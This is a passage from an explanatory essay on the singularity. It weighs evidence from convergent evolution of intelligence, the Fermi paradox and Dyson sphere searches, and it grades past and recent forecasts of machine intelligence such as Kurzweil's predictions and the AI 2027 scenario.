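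Lineweaver answers that these cases aren't independent. Octopuses and humans shared ancestors for about 85% of the roughly four billion years of life on Earth. Both inherited the same genes for building nerve cells, which an alien would not have. This limits what we can infer about other planets. But the shared genes explain only how large brains could evolve repeatedly, not why natural selection favoured them each time, so the repeated cases are still some evidence that intelligence is often useful.

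A more serious problem for the reply is that cleverness hasn't led to technology in other animals. Lineweaver points out that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope, though that would be hard to do underwater and without hands. Most octopuses live for only a year or two and never meet their parents, so they can't build on what earlier generations learned. The evidence for convergence therefore supports the idea that evolution tends to produce problem-solving, but a singularity also needs knowledge that accumulates.

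We can't rule out that another species would have evolved human-like intelligence if humans hadn't. The reassessment of the hard-steps model raises the possibility that one species with such intelligence prevents another from existing alongside it, so we might see only the first to evolve. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and made complex tools, but they died out after modern humans spread into Europe.

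### Increase or acceleration?

The singularity is a claim about accelerating growth, but in most of these lineages relative brain size rose and then levelled off. In crows and ravens, it rose when the group originated about 10 million years ago and then stayed high. An extinct dolphin described in *New records of the dolphin Albertocetus meffordorum* had an EQ of about 2.6 roughly 30 million years ago, already within the range of living dolphins and their close relatives. Most researchers have also seen a second rapid rise in the dolphins' branch around 15 million years ago. But Waugh and Thewissen (2021), in *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans*, found that inconsistent body-size estimates had distorted the earlier part of the record.

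Hominins are the best candidate for accelerating growth. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compares several models of how hominin brains grew relative to their bodies. In the best model, the trend towards larger brains speeds up, and the model's score implies about 18 times as much support as a steady trend has. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* also finds faster growth in later species. But the growth wasn't smooth. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, Gingerich (2022) identified two periods of increase, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, each after a long period with little change.

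Even this acceleration was slow by the standards of technology. A fourfold increase in seven million years is an average doubling time of more than three million years. Human brains have also shrunk somewhat since the late Stone Age, so their growth can't explain the recent acceleration in technology and isn't a precedent for it.

### Why a singularity might be visible from far away

Runaway growth on another planet could be easier to detect than an intelligent animal such as an octopus, because growth uses energy. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶. Our energy use would match the Sun's entire output in about a thousand years if it grew by 3% a year, or in about 44 years if it doubled every year.

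A civilization that wanted more energy would then have to spread to other stars. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that most estimates of the time needed to settle the whole galaxy are around 10 million years. The galaxy's disc is roughly 10 billion years old, so a civilization with a head start of 1% of that age, or 100 million years, would have had ten times as long as it needed. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?", and his question became known as the Fermi paradox.

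In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil argued that a civilization needs at most a few centuries to get from inventing radio to spreading outwards at close to the speed of light. Any civilization even slightly ahead of us should therefore have transformed its part of the galaxy already. Since we see no sign of this, he concluded that we are probably alone, or at least the most advanced.

Vinge had opened his 1983 article with another possibility, that something drastic happens to a species when it reaches our stage. A catastrophe could explain the silence, but he thought technological progress could make a species' future even harder to know. Although both men expected a singularity, Kurzweil took the silence to mean that nobody had reached one, while Vinge thought the silence might follow one.

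### Searching for waste heat

In 1960, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures that collect its light. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains that he had in mind a swarm of orbiting collectors, since a solid shell would be unstable. Most of the collected energy would eventually leave as heat, however it was used. A "Dyson sphere" should therefore make a star look unusually bright in infrared light, even if the civilization weren't trying to communicate.

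Astronomers have searched for this heat from whole galaxies and single stars. Sandberg and his co-authors report that a survey of 100,000 galaxies found none in which a civilization was using more than 85% of the starlight, and only a few consistent with more than 50%.

Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers at Uppsala University, examined about five million stars and in 2024 announced seven candidates whose excess infrared light could come from structures capturing 7% to 17% of the star's light. All seven are small, cool stars within about 1,000 light years of Earth. In part III of the *Project Hephaistos* series, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) found nothing unusual about the stars themselves and no clear explanation for the excess.

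The most likely explanation is dusty galaxies behind the stars. The infrared data came from a space telescope whose images are too blurred to separate a star from a galaxy almost directly behind it. Astronomers had already used radio observations to explain one candidate this way. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then found strong evidence of contamination in two more candidates and weaker evidence in others, but none in candidate D.

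In part IV of the series, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed candidates D and E with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope. In both cases the extra infrared light came from a distant galaxy that appears about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from the star. A Dyson sphere would have appeared at least a hundred times closer. The researchers think galaxies like these may explain all seven candidates.

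The original team had expected coincidences like this to account for only a minority of the candidates. The chance of a suitable galaxy lying close enough to a given star was about 1.2 in 100,000. The team applied that chance to the 200,000 stars detected at the relevant infrared wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. That estimate could be too low, because some of those stars may have been detected only because a galaxy was behind them. Applying the chance to all five million stars gives about 60, which is too high because other checks would have removed many of them.

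No candidate Dyson sphere has survived these checks. If one star in a million had a detectable Dyson sphere, the search should have found about five, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1%. The survey of galaxies could not have detected Dyson spheres that rare, since they would affect only about a millionth of a galaxy's light. But the search covered only five million stars, about one in 60,000 of those in our galaxy, and it could miss structures that were too cold or blocked too little light.

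### How many civilizations should we expect?

How surprising the silence is depends on how many civilizations we expected. People usually estimate the number with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilization remains detectable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that the Fermi paradox comes from using a single best guess for each factor, which ignores how uncertain the guesses are.

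"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example with nine made-up factors, each between 0 and 0.2, which are multiplied together to get the chance that a star has a civilization. If we use the average of 0.1 for each factor, that chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If we instead draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilizations, largely because a minority of galaxies have a great many.

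Their full calculation uses current scientific uncertainty about each factor and gives a mean of 27 million civilizations in our galaxy, but a median of 0.32. The table shows how the chance that we are alone changes as they account for different kinds of failure to detect other civilizations.

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in our galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
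| No civilization at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy-wide energy use in the survey | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" bases its prior probabilities mostly on uncertainty about how easily life begins, which it assumes covers about 200 orders of magnitude, so its exact figures depend on judgment. But even using only the spread of other researchers' published estimates, it found a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. It therefore seems that nobody should be confident that the galaxy ever contained other civilizations.

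The last row depends on the further assumption that civilizations tend to spread and settle permanently. Someone who doubts this should favor figures closer to those in the upper rows. Using the 99.6% as evidence for runaway growth would also be circular, because the calculation assumes that civilizations expand.

### What the silence counts against

We can separate these two questions with a formula. Let N be the expected number of civilizations that reached our level near enough and early enough for us to see what became of them. Let q be the chance that each one goes on to visible runaway growth. The expected number of visible cases is Nq. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−Nq).

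| Chance of visible runaway growth (q) | Chance of silence if N = 100 | Chance of silence if N = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99.99% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

If we expected 100 other civilizations, silence would practically rule out runaway growth as the usual outcome. If we expected 0.01, we would almost certainly hear nothing even if every civilization had a singularity, because there probably wouldn't be any others. Silence is therefore evidence against the combination of many civilizations and frequent visible growth, but not against runaway growth alone.

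Suppose somebody initially gives equal chances to N = 100 and N = 0.01 and, separately, to q = 1 and q = 0.01. After taking the silence into account, they should lower the chance that N = 100 from 50% to about 16%, but the chance that q = 1 only to 42%. The silence should therefore change their estimate of how many other civilizations exist much more than their view of what civilizations become.

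Kurzweil's inference is therefore valid if he is right that q is high, since a high q and a silent sky imply a low N. But he needs other evidence that q is high, because the silence would be at least as likely if q were low.

The chance q also combines the chance that a civilization has an intelligence explosion with the chance that it then grows in a way we could see. If 90% of civilizations have an explosion but only 1% of those grow visibly, q is 0.9%. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that exponential growth is unsustainable, so civilizations may exist without having spread through the galaxy. That would count against endless expansion, but a civilization could still transform itself beyond recognition before it reached a limit.

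### Expansion too fast to see

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that expanding civilizations may already control 40% to 50% of the universe. The paper defines "loud" civilizations as those that expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control.

Hanson and his co-authors first note that humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. If life has to get through six very unlikely steps to reach our level, the chance of completing them all grows as the sixth power of the time available, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most advanced life should therefore appear far in the future, on planets around stars that last much longer than the Sun. To explain our early date, they suppose that loud civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a species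 like ours has to appear before then or not at all.

We could fail to see a fast-expanding civilization because its light would arrive only shortly before it did. If we ignore the expansion of space, a civilization that starts a billion light years away and spreads at 90% of the speed of light reaches us 1.11 billion years later. We could see it coming for only the last 110 million years of that time. If it spread at 10% of the speed of light, we could see it coming for nine billion years. An empty sky is therefore weak evidence against very fast expansion, because anyone who could have seen such a civilization for long would probably have been displaced by it.

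The model makes the silence compatible with runaway growth, but the silence can't confirm the model, because Hanson and his co-authors used it to estimate the speed of expansion. They also used the date at which humanity appeared to estimate how often loud civilizations appear, so that estimate rests on one case. Planets around small, long-lived stars may also be poor places for life, in which case we aren't early. Hanson and his co-authors reply that this objection assumes life can develop only on planets much like Earth.

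If loud civilizations grow out of quiet ones, the model implies that we should expect another civilization ever to have existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilizations become loud. This is another version of the trade-off between N and q.

### Minds that turn inward

The futurist John Smart has suggested that advanced civilizations disappear from view because they succeed. Messerly (2016), in *The “Transcension Hypothesis” and the “Fermi Paradox”*, summarizes the idea as a universal process that leads civilizations into "inner space", in which they make their technology ever smaller, denser and more efficient until they live in something like a black hole. Smart's testable prediction is that signs of life on a planet should stop when its civilization has a singularity, so astronomers should find fewer planets with signs of life in the older, inner parts of the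 galaxy's habitable region.

Computers are becoming smaller and more efficient, but cheaper computation has so far led people to use more energy on it in total. The argument also depends on the turn inward being universal. If 99% of a million civilizations in the galaxy turned inward, 10,000 would still be left to expand. Sandberg and his co-authors make the same objection to theories in which civilizations destroy themselves, because self-destruction would have to be extremely reliable to keep a crowded galaxy silent.

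*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) offers a less extreme alternative, in which machines spread through space without giving off enough heat for us to notice. It recommends looking for small artefacts, perhaps on the Moon, as well as for galaxy-wide energy use. This is reasonable, but the quieter we assume the machines are, the less we can learn from not finding them.

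### One case, seen from the inside

We know of one planet where intelligence led to technology, our own. Whether this happens on half of all habitable planets or on one in a trillion, anyone who asks how likely it is will find that it happened on their own planet. Our existence therefore can't show that intelligence was likely to evolve.

The timing of events on Earth is weaker evidence of how likely they were than we might expect. In the hard-steps model, only a few planets complete all the very unlikely steps, because a planet where any of these steps takes its usual time runs out of time. On the few that succeed, each of these steps takes about the same time on average, whether its chance of happening in the time available was one in a hundred or one in a billion. Advances on Earth could therefore have come steadily even if completing them all took enormous luck.

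The same reasoning shows why the lack of a second case doesn't make a singularity impossible. Every technology was new once, and nuclear power had no precedent in the fossil record. We are also looking at our own case before any singularity has happened, and the history we see is consistent with one happening soon or never.

The discovery of life that began independently elsewhere, perhaps under the ice of one of Jupiter's moons, would show that life begins easily. This would raise N unless a later step turned out to be much harder. With a higher N, the absence of any sign of other civilizations would be stronger evidence that civilizations rarely undergo runaway growth that others can see.

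## Scoring the dated predictions

Animals and distant stars give us no example of a singularity to learn from, but forecasters have been predicting dates for machine intelligence since at least 1965, and some of those dates have passed. Their record can show whether a forecasting method tends to give dates that are too early or too late, though not whether a singularity will happen.

### What a fair score requires

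A forecaster has to fix the wording, the date and the threshold before anyone knows the outcome. Kurzweil did this in 2002, when he made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, judges try to tell a machine from a person by questioning both. They agreed that each judge would question each candidate for two hours. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found in 2025 that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute tests, but tests that short wouldn't settle the bet.

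Small changes in wording can move a date by decades. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When they were asked instead when machines could fully take over every occupation, their even-odds date was 2116.

Graders should count vague predictions separately, since whether they are scored as hits or misses depends on how friendly the judge is. They also need to allow for difficulty. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told its volunteers to mark "People will breathe oxygen" as true, because they were judging only accuracy. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100%, mostly because Caplan made very conservative predictions. A percentage therefore means little until we compare it with the score of a simple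 rival forecast, such as "the recent trend continues".

The Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts that state probabilities. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. None did, so he scores 0.6² = 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50%. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) describes a newer version of the score that runs from 0 to 100%, on which coin-flip guessing scores 50%.

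### The main dates so far

The table includes two recent forecasts. The verdict on Musk's forecast comes from *2025 in AI predictions*. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026) grades a 2024 essay of the same name by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not in the twentieth century | Missed |
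| Moravec, 1988 | Supercomputers will have enough power for human-level AI before 2010 | Right about the power by his own estimate, but no human-level AI followed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040, and far beyond it by 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045 | Open |
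| Musk, 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027, with an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 | Open |

The simplest alternative to each of these forecasts is "not by that date", which has been right every time so far. But even if the event were certain to happen eventually, that answer would be right for every date before it happened. The misses are evidence that forecasters tend to predict the event too early, but they don't show that it will never happen. Good also claimed only that his machine would more likely than not be built by the date he gave, so one miss doesn't refute him.

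Moravec's first forecast is the most instructive because it was right about hardware but wrong that human-level intelligence would follow. He put the brain's computing power at about 10¹³ calculations per second, and the fastest supercomputers had passed that figure by 2002. He then moved his date for human-level AI to 2040. Kurzweil has not changed either of his dates.

Among the older predictions, Vinge's has the next deadline after Kurzweil's 2029. It may be hard to tell whether Vinge was right, because he didn't specify a test and today's models already surpass people at some tasks.

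### Kurzweil's record, according to five judges

Kurzweil has published far more dated predictions than anyone else in the table, including 147 for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He graded those 147 himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), counting 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, sought independent judges for the same book. He split it into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine of the 18 volunteers who signed up online did the work, each taking the statements in a different random order. A second group worked through a volunteering site called Youtopia. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 judges. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's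 Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

| Judge | Predictions | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | A Wikipedia list | 7% | – |

Part of the gap comes from how the judges read the predictions. Kurzweil had forecast that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery. He counted this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He also counted predictions as essentially correct if they were a few years from coming true, since the book dated them only by decade. He had reason to read them so generously. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that his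 businesses, including nine-day courses costing $15,000, depended on his credibility.

The score also depends on how graders divide the text into predictions. The book forecast intelligent roads for long-distance travel and said that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true. Counted separately, they give Kurzweil a score of 50%, though the second required no foresight.

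Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The criticism of Kurzweil's self-assessment is well supported, but his skill as a forecaster is harder to check because nobody asked a rival in 1999 to judge the same statements.

A forecast about life expectancy leaves less room for interpretation. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. Luu puts the actual annual increase at the time at 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. The increase didn't speed up as forecast, so extending the recent trend would have been more accurate. By 2016 Kurzweil expected gains of more than a year every year to arrive in 2029, 18 years after his original deadline of 2011.

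Some readers think that most of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 had come true by 2019. If so, all his dates could be ten years too early, or things could take twice as long as he expects. These predictions fit both explanations, but the two imply different dates for the singularity. If his dates are ten years too early, it would move from 2045 to 2055. If things take twice as long, counting from 2005, it would move to 2085.

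### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo (another former OpenAI researcher) and several co-authors. In it, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for such a detailed story, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Some of the details were bound to be wrong, so the speed of events is a fairer test than the plot.

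AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that reality is moving at about 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario. That figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, largely because 7 of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group used the lowest of these figures as its headline, which counts in its favour.

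The result for METR's time horizon also depends on which curve it is compared with. A strict grader would use the curve the authors originally published, even though it contained an error. At 80% reliability, the horizon was growing at only 66% of that curve's pace, but at 104% of the pace of one curve from the authors' model.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. The two grades aren't directly comparable, because the update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and some older predictions about computing power. One dropped prediction was that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but a record of the scenario's accuracy should include that miss.

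The scenario did well on revenue. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The scenario overestimated public worry about AI, and it expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which hasn't happened. The prediction about how much AI speeds up AI research, which is the closest to the explosion argument, scored far below most of the others. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders attributed a figure of 17% mostly to a change of mind about how much AI had been helping at the start.

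At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would fully automate coding in mid-2027. This calculation delays the scenario's events but keeps its controversial trajectory. The scenario's explosion happens in 2027, so its predictions would have earned the same grade in 2026 whether progress was about to explode or continue steadily.

The forecasts now also assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, which the training pauses of 2026 already call into question.

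### Forecasting a year ahead

Short-term forecasts give quicker feedback. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers of 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, with what happened by the end of 2025.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
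| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though some were too high and others too low. Simply extrapolating past growth would have predicted revenue badly. Many forecasters assumed revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but they started from an outdated figure. Even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

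Half of the group expected machines to do every task better than people by 2030, and their forecasts were about as accurate as everyone else's. This limits what we can learn from a year of good forecasts. Someone can predict benchmark scores accurately and still expect human-level AI to take decades because they think the benchmarks leave out what matters.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a proven record in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their April and May forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon. The best model stood at 1.5 hours on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at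 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the remaining 255 days means one doubling every 216 days. METR's 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. At those rates, the 80% horizon would reach 3.7 or 5.8 hours by the end of the year. The experts expected growth slower than even the long-run trend, and the measured horizon had almost reached their forecast within three weeks. METR's tasks measure the newest models poorly, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but extrapolating the trend clearly did better here.

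### The sceptics' record

The same panel had underestimated AI before. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 about the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. The jump was smaller than it looks, but GPT-5.2 still reached the level forecast for the end of 2030 about five years early.

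An older, broader contest gave a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 questions that 169 people answered in 2022. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that the superforecasters did so more. Their good general judgment evidently didn't make up for their expectation that AI would improve at a more ordinary rate.

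*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Neither the panel's underestimates on benchmarks nor Musk's early date proves whether the panel is right about superintelligence.

Other sceptics claimed that progress had already stalled. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". GPT-4 appeared a year later. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, commentators again suggested that AI had stopped improving much, but the best score on Epoch's index kept rising at close to its earlier rate. Both claims were wrong about capability, but Marcus's argument that larger models would remain unreliable has held up better, since models still make confident mistakes.

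Few sceptics publish predictions that others could grade, but *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of 2027. Because it sets no threshold for "meaningfully", METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic could count for or against the forecast.

### What experts believe about an explosion

In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If that agreement happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The 2050 date is conditional, so the experts' answers together imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, rising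 to 50% in the late 2050s.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expect much earlier dates. In July 2026, the site listed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a general one. Its definitions differ from the institute's, so the gap reflects differences in wording as well as opinion.

These predictions give dates for human-level AI, while an intelligence explosion is a claim about what happens afterward. Grace and her colleagues asked about an explosion separately in a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They described an argument that once AI does nearly all research, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought this argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% thought the chances about even, and 50% thought it unlikely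 or quite unlikely.

Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But people can worry about a risk without thinking it likely, and the interviewees disagreed about what would happen once AI could do the research by itself.

Beliefs like these show how persuasive experts find the argument. They would be good evidence if the experts had observed several intelligence explosions, or had a record of predicting when feedback in research speeds up and when it fades. Nobody has such a record. The experts are judging the same models and early data as everyone else, so treating their opinions as further evidence would count that data twice.

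Correctly predicting when AI will match human researchers doesn't show that a forecaster is right about what happens next. Suppose two forecasters both expect this in 2032, but one thinks the returns to software research, r, will then be 1.2 and the other thinks 0.8. With a fixed supply of chips, the first expects progress to keep speeding up and the second expects it to slow down. If AI does match human researchers in 2032, both forecasters will get the same score for their dates.

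An early date could even make an explosion less likely. If companies reach human-level AI in 2030 by greatly increasing their spending every year, they may run short of money just as the loop has to sustain itself.

A more useful survey would have respondents directly predict what happens after a given result. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would speed up under several hypothetical conditions. Eighteen people are too few for firm conclusions, but if one of those conditions occurs, anyone can compare their predictions with what follows.
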